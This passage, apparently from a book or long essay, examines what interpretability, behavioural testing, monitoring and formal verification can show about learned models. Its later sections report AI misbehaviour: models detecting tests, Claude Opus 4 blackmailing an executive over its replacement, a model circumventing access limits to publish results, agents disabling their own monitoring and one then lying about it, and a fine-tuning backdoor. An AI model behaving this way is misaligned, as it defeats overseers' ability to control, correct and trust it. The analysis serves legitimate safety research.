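*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) did look inside the model, and traced much of the failure to how Vafa and colleagues had set up the problem.

They began with the 7,000 bins. Each bin starts training with its own random code, so nothing tells the network that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. It has to learn the map from the data, and it had learned it badly. The best linear probe recovered a bin's true coordinate from its code with an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. A network that cannot represent distances accurately has little chance of finding a law that depends on distance. In smaller experiments on sine waves, the error in the map grew with the number of bins V and shrank with the number of training tokens D:

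1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15

By this formula, someone who doubles the number of bins needs about 2.2 times as much data to get an equally good map.

One remedy is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried that and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues found that this was probably because each prediction becomes an input to the next, so small errors build up until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies off to infinity. When Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training, the network learned to predict from imperfect inputs, and ordinary numbers then worked better than bins at every amount of data they tried.

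This still did not produce a Newtonian network. For that, they also had to shorten the *context*, the number of past positions available to the network. Newton's laws need only two. If Δt is a short time step and rᵢ is the planet's position at step i, then

rᵢ₊₁ ≈ 2rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁ + (Δt)² aᵢ

where aᵢ is the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. Once the network has two positions, the acceleration is the only thing it lacks.

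In the network with a context of two positions, a linear probe recovered the force from the network's activity with an R² of about 0.999, but the dimensions of the ellipse with an R² of only about 0.9. With a context of 100 positions, the R² was about 0.998 for the ellipse and about 0.9 for the force. So the long-context network had apparently learned Kepler's description, fitting a curve to the past positions and continuing it. It also predicted future positions more accurately than the short-context network, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise.

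That last result matters most for premise 1, because training and model selection normally favor the network that predicts more accurately, and here that was the one without the force law.

The reply does refute a broader reading of the original experiment, that transformers cannot learn Newtonian physics from orbits. One transformer failed under one set of choices, some of which had nothing to do with physics. But Liu and colleagues knew the answer in advance, and they chose a context of two because Newton's equation needs two positions. Their simulated suns also all had the same mass and stayed at the centre of the map, so the network never had to discover how gravity depends on mass.

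They also acknowledge that a probe finds only what someone already knows to look for. A scientist in Kepler's time with the same network and probing method would have had no reason to search for an inverse-square force. Boge raised a similar difficulty about particle collisions, where physicists could test only for quantities they had thought of.

### Whether the network uses what a probe finds

A successful probe shows that a quantity is present in a network's activity, but the network's predictions may not depend on it. In *The Objective Decides*, Liao and Cao (2026) demonstrated this with a network that predicts the motion of a pendulum. A linear probe could read the pendulum's energy from the network's activity with an R² of 1.00. They then replaced the part of the activity that encoded the energy with the same part from a different state of the pendulum. If the network relied on the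 energy, its prediction should have shifted to match, but the change in the prediction was essentially uncorrelated with the change in energy (a correlation of −0.01).

A similar result appeared in a much larger network, Poseidon, a 158-million-parameter model of fluids and similar systems. Kinetic energy was readable with an R² of 0.92, but the correlation after a swap was only 0.06. The swap test could miss some influence, because a network may store copies of a quantity elsewhere in its activity. Still, in another experiment, Liao and Cao compared twelve models that all encoded the relevant quantity perfectly, so someone using a probe would have approved all of them. On data unlike their training data, six were right every time and the other six only 14% of the time.

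How far this undermines the force result is debatable. A network can predict a pendulum's next position from its present position and speed, without the energy, but predicting a planet's next position requires the acceleration, so the two-step network is more likely to have used it. However, rearranging the two-step equation gives the acceleration as roughly a weighted sum of the two input positions and the output position. A probe might therefore find the force in almost any accurate two-step network, however the network computed its prediction. Liao and Cao warn against drawing conclusions from quantities that overlap with the output in this way. An R² of 0.999 is thus weaker evidence of a Newtonian network than it looks, and swapping one force for another would be a better test.

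Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark, in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, carried out a test of that kind on a simpler system. They trained transformers to predict a damped oscillator, such as a weight on a spring that gradually comes to rest. Its position x and velocity v at one moment determine their values a time Δt later:

(x, v) at time t + Δt = e^(AΔt) · (x, v) at time t

Here A is a small table of numbers that depends on the spring and the friction, and e^(AΔt) is its *matrix exponential*, a standard tool for such equations. The researchers listed five methods the network might use and looked for traces of each. The matrix exponential explained the network's activity best, and when they altered its encoding inside the network, the predictions changed as the formula implied.

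At least one transformer modelled an oscillator using a method that a physicist would recognise, and the evidence for this goes beyond a probe. However, the researchers had to guess the method before they could find it, and the oscillator is one of the simplest systems in physics.

### Formulas extracted from networks

Guessing is less of a problem if a computer can search for the formula. In *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) trace this idea through programs such as BACON and Eureqa, which fitted equations directly to data. They argue that the most visible work on AI in physics has since moved from explicit laws to networks that only predict, roughly reversing the history of physics. But some researchers have combined the two approaches by training a network first and then searching for formulas that describe its parts.

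Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues did this in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (2020). They used a *graph neural network*, which treats each body as a point and applies the same learned function to every pair of points. A second function adds up the results for each body and uses the sum to predict its motion. Forces on a body also add up, so the function for pairs naturally corresponds to the force between two bodies. The researchers trained that function to describe each interaction with as few numbers as possible. They then ran symbolic regression on it alone, which is far easier than finding a formula for the whole network.

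The method recovered known force laws from simulations. It also produced a previously unknown formula from a simulation of dark matter, which estimates the concentration of dark matter from the masses of nearby structures. The formula predicted better than the network it came from on data unlike the training data. This is one of the clearest cases of people learning something new about a phenomenon from a trained model, although the formula describes a simulation and does not explain why the relationship holds.

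Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues applied the approach to the real solar system in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2023). They trained a graph network on 30 years of positions of the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, then used symbolic regression on the learned force and recovered Newton's law of gravity. The training also estimated the masses, so they did not have to supply them.

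This result looks much better than Vafa and colleagues', but the researchers had built a lot of physics into the network. They required it to obey Newton's second law (force equals mass times acceleration) and his third (every force has an equal and opposite one). They also required the force to work the same way everywhere and in every direction. The network only had to find how the force depends on mass and distance. That is still a discovery from data, and a larger one than fitting the six numbers of Gauss's orbit for Ceres, but setting up the experiment required already knowing most of Newton's mechanics.

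### Teaching AlphaZero's chess to grandmasters

Chess offers a test without this advantage. DeepMind's program AlphaZero became stronger than any human by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to find ideas in its network that strong players lacked, and then to teach those ideas to them.

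AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations. The researchers took positions where it preferred one continuation to another, and recorded the network's activity along each. Call the activity z⁺ on the preferred line and z⁻ on the rejected one. They searched for a list of weights v, with as many zeros as possible, such that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step of the two lines. Each such v was a candidate concept, something that AlphaZero's network registered more strongly in the lines it preferred. It had no name, and nobody knew in advance what it would mean.

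Most candidate concepts were useless, so the researchers filtered them. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept, and kept the concept only if this version then chose the final version's moves more often in new positions of the same kind. They also discarded concepts that they could describe just as well using patterns from human games as patterns from AlphaZero's own games.

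Four leading grandmasters then tried to find the best moves in a set of positions, studied AlphaZero's moves and lines for those positions, and tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set.

The study is encouraging, and its search for concepts did not depend on anyone proposing them first. But it had only four players and no comparison group that studied something else for the same time, so some of the improvement could have come from practice or from easier positions at the end. It counted a move as correct only if AlphaZero would have played it. The grandmasters also learned from examples, without a verbal statement of the concept, so we can't tell how well they understood why the moves worked. In Räz and Beisbart's terms, the players may have gained objectual understanding without much explanatory understanding.

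Chess also suits this approach unusually well, in ways that biology and engineering rarely do. Its rules define the whole phenomenon, so link uncertainty hardly arises, and anyone can check an idea by playing it out.

### Large models of cells, proteins and fluids

Scientists now train *foundation models*, large networks that learn from broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Researchers have found recognisable knowledge in some of them. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) gives the example of protein models, which have internal features that correspond to binding sites and common structural patterns. Biologists already knew about these sites and patterns, but nobody had labelled them for the models.

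Models of single cells have been more disappointing. Geneformer and scGPT each learned from measurements of gene activity in about 30 million cells. Biologists hoped to learn from the models which genes control which. An obvious place to look was *attention*, the part of a transformer that governs how much its representation of one gene draws on another.

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, checked this against laboratory experiments that turned down one gene at a time and recorded which others reacted. He used AUC to measure how well a score ranked the genes that reacted above those that didn't. Geneformer's attention scored 0.704. A simple correlation between the genes' activity scored 0.703, so training on the 30 million cells appeared to have added nothing. An even simpler method, which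 ranked each gene by how much its activity varied overall and ignored which gene had been turned down, scored 0.881.

Kendiukhov also disabled the 50 attention units that best matched known cases of gene control. The score barely changed, whereas disabling 20 randomly chosen units lowered it slightly. In another cell type, attention did score higher than correlation (0.75 versus 0.66), but the variation of single genes was again a better guide than either.

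These tests don't rule out that knowledge of gene control sits outside the attention units, but *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) makes that less likely. The paper reports a search through the wider activity of both models using sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into simpler features. Between 29% and 59% of the features matched known biology, such as groups of genes that work together. But the score was only 6.2% on a test of whether features responded specifically when an experiment disturbed a gene. The models had learned which genes tend to be active together, which is mostly what their training data contained, but very little about which genes cause changes in others.

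It is harder to say what a model has learned about fluids. In *Sparse Probes and Murky Physics*, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026) examined Walrus, a network with 1.3 billion parameters trained on nineteen kinds of physical simulation. They chose one of the simplest simulations, in which layers of fluid slide past each other and curl into whirls. They used a sparse autoencoder to split one of the network's layers into 22,528 features, then ranked the features by how closely each followed the total amount of swirling in the fluid.

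The best feature had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the swirling, but about a tenth of all the features passed the test for statistical significance, so the ranking did little to single out the important ones. Early in two of the simulations, the same features were active in matching regions of the flow. Later the regions no longer matched, and a feature that had seemed to mark the edge of a current became active elsewhere. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald studied one layer with one tool and cannot tell whether the inconsistency comes from the network or from their method, so they do not claim that Walrus lacks the physics.

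Other experiments avoid this problem by comparing a model's behaviour with known equations. *Do Tabular Foundation Models Know Physics?* (Tenachi, Hezaveh and colleagues, 2026) tested four networks that fill in missing entries in tables, using data from 316 physical equations. Within the range of the data, the networks generally beat six conventional methods. But when the researchers gave them part of a damped oscillation and asked for the rest, all four networks' predictions flattened out within about half a cycle. The networks also did not seem to exploit the units of the quantities, which a physicist can use to simplify a problem before looking at any data. However, this is a weak test of what such networks could learn, because they had not been trained on physical laws and received the numbers without the units.

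The same gap appears in networks that choose actions. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) studied three systems that learn to control simulated devices, such as a pendulum or a cart balancing a pole. Each system includes a component that predicts the consequences of an action. When the systems worked from images, some did well at the task even though this component's predictions went wrong within a few steps. In one system, they removed the parts that estimated rewards and chose actions, and planned with the prediction component alone. Performance on the pendulum and the cart dropped sharply, so the other parts had been making up for a poor model of the device.

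### What separates the successes from the failures

Posner and colleagues argue from results like these that interpreting a model is a different task from interpreting the world. They conclude that designers must encourage networks to learn reusable mechanisms during training. The orbit experiments support this conclusion, since Liu and colleagues obtained a force only after restricting the network, and Lemos and colleagues only after building in most of mechanics. AlphaZero is a counterexample to any strict version of the claim, because its training rewarded only winning. However, self-play let it try moves and see what happened, which a network trained on records of cells or orbits cannot do.

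The failures also differ in kind. The original orbit transformer missed a short law that certainly exists. The single-cell models learned real patterns, but not the causal ones biologists wanted. The long-context network of Liu and colleagues in one sense succeeded, because ellipses correctly describe orbits at the level of Kepler's laws. Whether it "taught us nothing" depends on the purpose, since an ellipse is enough to point a telescope but not to plan a rocket's route, which requires knowing the forces.

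The experiments make premise 1 more than a bare possibility. Models trained only to predict often become accurate without learning the underlying law, even when the law is simple and the data are plentiful. Learned models have sometimes taught people something new about their subject, as with the dark-matter formula and AlphaZero's concepts. Such cases are few, and in most of the other successes, scientists found in a network what they had put into it or already knew to look for. They can't do this for a disease like schizophrenia, where nobody knows what the right answer looks like.

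### Asking language models for the law

A different approach is to have a model propose the law itself in a form people can read. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen language models on 118 problems from six sciences. The models could run code, fit formulas and compare them before submitting one.

Half of the test used simulated worlds. The researchers added new terms to a published law, so that a model could not succeed just by remembering the textbook formula, and let each model choose measurements to make in a simulation that followed the altered law. GPT-6 recovered the complete law in 42% of the worlds, and the weakest model, GPT-4o-mini, in none. Where all the models could recite the published formula beforehand, they recovered that part of the law 92% of the time on average, compared with 61% where none of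 them could. They recovered the complete law about 12% to 13% of the time in both cases. On one problem about the absorption of light, all fourteen models found the familiar formula and none found the added terms.

These scores are rising quickly. On a scale that gives partial credit, GPT-6 scored 72% and GPT-5.5 scored 58%. A model that can find an unfamiliar law in two out of five worlds is already a useful scientific assistant, and people can read that law without many of the difficulties of looking inside a network.

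The other half of the test used real data, and it shows that a readable formula can have the same fault as an opaque network. Huang and colleagues scored each formula for how well it fitted new data, and separately for scientific validity, such as whether it behaved sensibly at extreme values. When they compared pairs of formulas for the same problem, the one that fitted better was also more valid in only 53.6% of comparisons, counting ties as half, which is little better than chance. In one nuclear-physics problem, a model's best-fitting formula contained a resonance peak that does not exist. A physicist can find such a peak by plotting the formula and comparing it with what is known about the nucleus.

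## What passing tests shows about a model's conduct

People who cannot interpret a model can still test its behavior. According to premise 3, neither such tests nor formal proofs show that a model will act as intended in the situations that matter. Almost all the evidence that developers publish about large models comes from tests, so it is important to know what a perfect result rules out.

### The limit that a clean record sets

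Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it. Testers try it n times, independently, on cases from the same mixture that it will meet in use. The chance that they see no failures is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If p is large, a clean record would be a remarkable piece of luck. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%, so they look for the p at which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and so

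p ≈ 3/n

If the failure rate were higher than 3/n, testers would have had a better than 95% chance of seeing at least one failure in n tests. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this formula to surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications from new keyhole operations. They credit it to the statistician Hanley and give it for n above 30.

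After 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.03%, at 95% confidence. People may use a popular language model a billion times, so the test results are consistent with anything from zero to about 300,000 failures. To lower the limit to one failure in a billion uses, testers would need three billion tests without a failure.

Even this limit depends on two assumptions, the first being that the tests are independent. If the 10,000 tests are 100 scenarios, each reworded 100 times, and the system responds the same way to every rewording of a scenario, they count as only 100 tests and the limit is 3%.

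The other assumption, that use resembles the tests, matters more. Suppose 1% of real use is of a kind that the tests never included. The clean record puts no limit on failures there, so the limit on the overall rate becomes

0.99 × 0.03% + 0.01 × 100% ≈ 1.03%

or about 10 million failures in a billion uses. More tests of the old kind would hardly help, because even an infinite number of them would leave the 1% untouched.

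### Shortcuts

A *shortcut* is a pattern that gives the right answers in the training and test data but has little to do with what the makers wanted the model to learn. The asthma rule was one. John Zech and colleagues reported another in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018) and showed where it came from.

Zech and colleagues trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and from the US National Institutes of Health. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the others. Ranking patients' likelihood of pneumonia by hospital alone would therefore give an AUC of 0.861. Another network, which they trained to identify the hospital from the X-ray, was right more than 99.9% of the time.

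The pneumonia network scored 0.931 on held-out X-rays from the two hospitals it was trained on, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University's hospitals. To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates between the training hospitals caused the drop, the researchers selected X-rays so that both had the same rate. The network then did about as well in Indiana as on its own test set. When they made the rate at one hospital ten times higher than at the other, the network's score rose on held-out X-rays but not on those from Indiana.

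Using the shortcut raised the network's score on the held-out test, so a developer choosing between two networks by their test scores would have picked the one that relied more on which hospital the data came from.

### Models with equal scores

A test at a third hospital can expose a shortcut in one network, but another network trained in the same way on the same data may have a different weakness. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues called this *underspecification* in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A training procedure is underspecified when it can return many models that score about the same on held-out data and nothing in the procedure settles which one it returns.

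One of their illustrations is an epidemic. In the standard model, infections at first grow at the rate β − γ, where β is the rate at which an infected person infects others and γ is the rate of recovery. Data from the first weeks reveal the difference between the two numbers but not the numbers themselves. To use invented figures, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.3 per day fit the early cases exactly as well as β = 0.3 and γ = 0.1. The largest share of the population infected at one time, however, is

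1 − (1 + ln R)/R, where R = β/γ

which is about 9% for the first pair and 30% for the second. A health service that chose between them by their fit to the early data would be tossing a coin.

The training data leave many of a network's parameters undetermined. D'Amour and colleagues trained sets of networks that differed only in the random numbers used during training. Their networks for diagnosing diabetic eye disease scored nearly the same on held-out data but differed much more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data. Similarly, Liao and Cao's twelve physics models from 2026 appeared equally good when tested with a probe but performed differently on unfamiliar data.

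Results for a single language model can depend just as heavily on the choice of test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety report on the model, describes very hard hacking exercises in which the testers had planted a second way to get the answer through off-limits equipment. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attacked this equipment in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did. The UK's AI Security Institute also gave Astra hard hacking exercises, but in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions, such as trying to get harmful code into outside software projects, in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out using it.

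OpenAI did not conclude that Astra respects the boundaries of its tasks, though someone who had seen only the first result might have. Six days after publishing the report, OpenAI added that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

### When a system can tell that it is in a test

The X-ray network's test differed by accident from its later use. The problem is harder if a system behaves differently when it is being tested. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines whether tests could then single out what a system is *aligned* to, meaning the aims or rules that govern its behaviour in every situation, tested or not.

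Write h for everything that has happened in an exchange so far, a for the system's next action, and z for anything the system can observe that tends to go with being tested, such as the format of the questions. The behaviour of a system A is then a set of probabilities π_A(a | h, z). The theorem has three assumptions:

1. The testers see only a finite set of histories h.
2. A system's behaviour may depend on z.
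3. Some pair of systems, A and B, behave identically in all the tested histories and differently in others.

Under these assumptions, no such test can tell A from B. The proof multiplies out the probability of a complete test record:

P_A(record) = average over z of [ testers' moves × π_A(a₁ | h₁, z) × π_A(a₂ | h₂, z) × … ]

The testers' moves have the same probabilities whether they are testing A or B, and by assumption 3, so do the system's actions. A and B are therefore equally likely to produce any given record, so the record alone provides no evidence about which one was tested.

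Assumption 3 nearly assumes the conclusion. Santos-Grueiro calls the result conditional and does not estimate how likely training is to produce a system like B. The problem differs from ordinary induction, in which a bridge that has carried a thousand lorries might collapse under the next one. Engineers can load the bridge with ordinary traffic, and the bridge does not respond to being inspected. If testers can sample real use, the 3/n limit applies to B's behaviour there. But if B behaves differently whenever it is tested, they never get such a sample, and adding tests does not help.

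A small simulation in the same paper shows how much a program's failure rate can differ between testing and use. The program has to cross a 10 × 10 grid without stepping into lava. In the test layouts, visible guardrails always surround the bridge, but in use they are there only half the time. One program avoids lava everywhere. Another takes the safe path when it detects many guardrails and a risky shortcut otherwise. Over 100,000 test runs each, the first failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In use, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%.

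This can happen even if the program has no concept of a test. Santos-Grueiro also describes a program that relies on guardrails to find its way, much as the X-ray network could rely on the hospital, and the theorem covers both cases. His demonstration with a language model is less convincing. He trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, to output one label when its instructions announced an evaluation and another when they announced deployment. It gave the correct label every time with the wording used in training, but only 15.9% of the time when he rephrased the announcement, mostly because it stopped producing either label.

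A further result in the paper points towards a remedy. Let R be whether the system is in a test or in use, and I(Z; R) the amount of information that its observations carry about R. Let V be the largest difference between test and use in the probability of any kind of behaviour. Then

V ≤ √(2 · I(Z; R))

If the observations carry no information about R, V is zero and the system must behave the same way in tests as in use. More realistic tests therefore help, but they would have to be extremely realistic. Suppose a system's observations let it tell tests from use correctly 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its failure rate in use could still be 10 percentage points higher than in tests, which is over 300 times the 0.03% limit that 10,000 tests without a failure seemed to guarantee.

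Realism on that scale is hard to achieve. To predict how Astra would behave at work, OpenAI replayed 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff in a simulated workspace. It then asked another model to pick out the real record from pairs of one real and one simulated. The model was right 57.4% of the time, which is not far from guessing, but a more capable judge might have scored higher.

### What developers have measured

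Language models often recognise tests. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reported Anthropic's finding that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 could often tell when it was being tested. Developers usually measure this by searching a model's *chain of thought* (the reasoning it writes before answering) for remarks that the situation may be a test.

In OpenAI's replayed coding tasks, such remarks appeared in 9.6% of Astra's runs and 2.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The rate in the original records was 0.76%, although those came from a mixture of models. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found much higher rates in its own artificial scenarios. They were 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5, 41.1% for Astra at a high reasoning setting, and 50.6% for Astra at the maximum. Given the recognition rates and only three days of testing, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were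 not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

It is harder to establish whether models behave differently because they recognise a test. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) describes a scenario in which a model learns that a company executive plans to replace it, and also learns something compromising about him. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that the scenario was a test. But nobody assigned runs to the two groups at random. The model may have thought more about the situation in some runs, which could have made it both more likely to suspect a test and less likely to blackmail.

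Anthropic later stopped relying on tests of this type for some models. It withheld full results for its blackmail scenario and two similar ones from the Claude Haiku 4.5 report, because the model's output so often included remarks that it was in a test (quoted in Willison, 2025). The company added that the tests were many similar variants of three scenarios, so they also lacked the independence that the 3/n limit requires.

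OpenAI tried to check how much Astra's results had benefited from the model recognising that it was being tested. Across all the replayed tasks, Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had mentioned a test, the reduction was about 57%. This suggests that the improvement was not just a result of Astra behaving better when it recognised a test, at least where recognition shows in the written reasoning. However, Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 recognised tests at significant rates without always saying so.

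Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. In the AI Security Institute's hacking exercises, Astra often said in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated, and it sometimes correctly pointed out flaws in the simulation. If it attacked outside projects only because it had worked out that they were fake, the result is weaker evidence of what it would do to real ones. The institute does not yet know whether that was the reason, and it notes that in earlier incidents models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before overstepping.

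### Networks that are identical until the next update

Developers often train a model further after testing it, for example to adapt it to a customer's needs. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that tests before such an update cannot guarantee good behaviour after it, even if they covered every possible input.

The reason is that different weights can produce the same function. The smallest example is a network with two weights, u and v, that computes

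f(x) = u · v · x

Suppose one network has u = 1 and v = 1, and another has u = 10 and v = 0.1. Both return x for every x, so no test of their outputs can tell them apart. Now train each for a single step on one example, in which the input is 1 and the correct output is 1.1. Both outputs are too low by 0.1. With a step size of 0.1, training changes the weights as follows:

new u = u + 0.1 × 0.1 × v

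new v = v + 0.1 × 0.1 × u

The correction changes both of the first network's weights to 1.01, so it now computes about 1.02x. The same small correction changes the second network's weights to 10.001 and 0.2, so it now computes about 2.00x, roughly double its earlier output.

Bakman and colleagues apply this idea to the last part of a larger network, where the weights form two tables of numbers, W₁ and W₂, and the output is W₂W₁x. For any invertible table A,

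(W₂A⁻¹)(AW₁)x = W₂W₁x

so A has no effect on the outputs. It does affect what a training step does to them. The proof shows how to choose A so that, after one step on some given harmless data, the network responds to a chosen input with a chosen forbidden output. The conditions are mild. For instance, the network must make some error on the harmless data, because otherwise the step would change nothing. A second theorem shows that the number of forbidden outputs someone could hide in this way can grow in proportion to the number of hidden units.

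This result is stronger than Santos-Grueiro's in that it doesn't depend on the tests being finite or on the system recognising them. But it is narrower, because the network actually behaves well until someone updates it.

To test whether language models can have this fault, the researchers trained two of them to behave well at first but badly after one further training step on 32 ordinary instructions. The altered Llama-3.2-3B gave safe answers to 95.4% of a set of harmful requests before the step and 8.5% after it. The unaltered model's rate went from 97.5% to 97.3%. A step on instructions from a different collection also triggered the fault, reducing safe answers to 22.3%, but a step on mathematics problems barely did, leaving them at 92.3%.

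The researchers built these models to fail, and they do not claim that ordinary training produces anything so extreme. The altered models also did not exactly match the originals, so a thorough enough test might have found a difference beforehand. A developer can guard against such failures by repeating the tests after each of its own updates, but it cannot do this when other people download the weights and train them further. The theorem also applies only to people who see only the outputs. In the small example, anyone who could see the weights would notice that they were 10 and 0.1 instead of 1 and 1.

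### Limited release and monitoring

Developers can reasonably reply that they don't have to rely on tests before release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work unaided for very long periods, which had unwanted habits that the company's existing tests had missed. In one case, its user told it to post some results only on an internal channel, but a benchmark's instructions asked for a public submission. Earlier models had given up when they met the restrictions on their access, but this one spent an hour finding a way around them and then submitted the results publicly.

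Only some of OpenAI's staff had access, and the company was watching the model, so it could withdraw it, turn the failures into new tests, retrain it and add a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour and missed only minor cases. The company then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards.

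Limited release deals directly with the main weakness of the 3/n limit, because its cases come from real use. A developer can start with a few users and admit more as the clean record grows, as long as the new users resemble the old ones. The record is only as good as the monitoring, though. If a monitor catches a fraction c of failures, then n uses without an alarm give a limit of

p ≈ 3/(c · n)

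In the 54,218 replayed tasks, OpenAI's monitor never flagged Astra at the highest severity level, which the company reserves for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. This result puts the upper limit at about 55,000 such actions in a billion similar tasks if the monitor catches all of them, or 110,000 if it catches half. Nobody knows what share it catches, and that share may be lowest for the failures that matter most. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when instructed to.

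In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents (models that carry out tasks using software tools) had taken routine coding instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring of their own work, and that one of them had then falsely denied it. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the company thought this might be harmless over-persistence but had no "satisfying explanation". Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) adds that OpenAI did not rank the incidents among its most severe. Because OpenAI could not explain the behaviour, even though it could read the agents' reasoning, it is hard to predict which other instructions would have the same effect.

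Incidents do at least change developers' risk estimates. In 2026, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk that misaligned models would cause catastrophic harm from very low to low, because disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain.

How much protection all this gives depends on whether people can tolerate the first failure. A hospital that tracks its low-risk patients can withdraw a model after a few unexpected deaths, but it cannot help the patients who died. Agents that act faster than anyone can review them can also do irreversible harm before anyone intervenes. OpenAI warns in its developer guide, *Misalignment monitoring*, that an action may be complete before the monitor identifies a concern, and that stopping the agent does not undo it.

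## Proving that a network has a property, and stating what we intend

A test covers only the cases that someone tries, and a monitor may detect a failure only after it has done harm. A proof could cover every case in a stated range before anyone uses the system. According to Premise 3, this is still not enough to show that a model will act as intended. That may be true because proofs about large networks are too hard to find, or because the properties that people can prove fall short of what they want.

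*Formal verification* of a network f begins with a person choosing an input region R, which is a set of possible inputs, and an output condition S. The claim to settle is

f(x) satisfies S, for every x in R

A program called a *verifier* then looks for a proof of the claim or for a *counterexample*, an input in R whose output breaks the condition. It may run out of time before finding either. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. Proving the claim is harder, because R usually contains far more inputs than a computer could try.

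### A network with two units

Many networks combine weighted sums with a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with 0:

relu(x) = max(0, x)

Suppose that two units both compute relu(x), that the output subtracts one from the other, and that the input can be anything from −1 to 1:

y = relu(x) − relu(x), for x in [−1, 1]

A person can see at once that y is always 0. Whether a verifier can prove it depends on what it keeps track of.

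The method that needs the least computation uses *interval bounds*, which record only the lowest and highest value each unit can take. Here each unit lies between 0 and 1, so the difference might be as low as 0 − 1 or as high as 1 − 0, which gives y a range of [−1, 1]. This range is correct but nearly useless, because interval bounds don't record that the two units are always equal.

*Linear bounds* keep part of that fact. Over this range, relu(x) lies between two straight lines:

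½x ≤ relu(x) ≤ ½x + ½

Subtracting the lower line from the upper one cancels the x and leaves y ≤ ½. In the same way, y ≥ −½.

To get the exact answer, the verifier has to *split* the problem by the sign of x. If x is positive or 0, both units equal x, so y = x − x = 0. If x is negative, both units equal 0, so y is again 0. The verifier also needs the linear expressions, because interval bounds alone would still give [−1, 1] for the positive half.

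The amount of computation a verifier needs depends on the claim. Linear bounds are enough to prove that y never exceeds 0.6, but the verifier must split the problem into cases to prove that y never exceeds 0.1. Loose bounds leave some true claims unproved, though they don't lead to false proofs. When a proof fails, the user can't tell whether the network violates the claim or the bounds are too loose. According to the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), bounding methods can make "stupid mistakes" because of loose bounds and still work well in practice.

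### Why splitting gets expensive

Each ReLU unit whose input could be positive or negative doubles the number of cases, so k such units can produce 2ᵏ cases. Ten units give 1,024 cases and 300 units give about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A verifier can't simply deal with each unit separately, because later layers of the network combine their outputs.

The difficulty of verification comes from the problem as well as the method. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites a 2017 result by Guy Katz and colleagues that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Roughly, this means that a proposed counterexample is quick to check, but a method that could always quickly tell whether one exists would also quickly solve a large family of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

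Logic puzzles belong to that family, and a ReLU network can represent one. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. The statement "A or B or not C" fails only when a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1, and the unit

relu(c − a − b)

outputs 1 in that case and 0 in every other. If a network adds up one such unit for each statement in the puzzle, the total is 0 exactly when all the statements hold. It also has to make sure that each variable is really 0 or 1 rather than something in between. Two more units per variable can do this, because for x between 0 and 1

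relu(x) − 2 · relu(x − ½)

is 0 only at the two ends. So asking whether any input brings all these quantities to 0 is the same as asking whether the puzzle has a solution.

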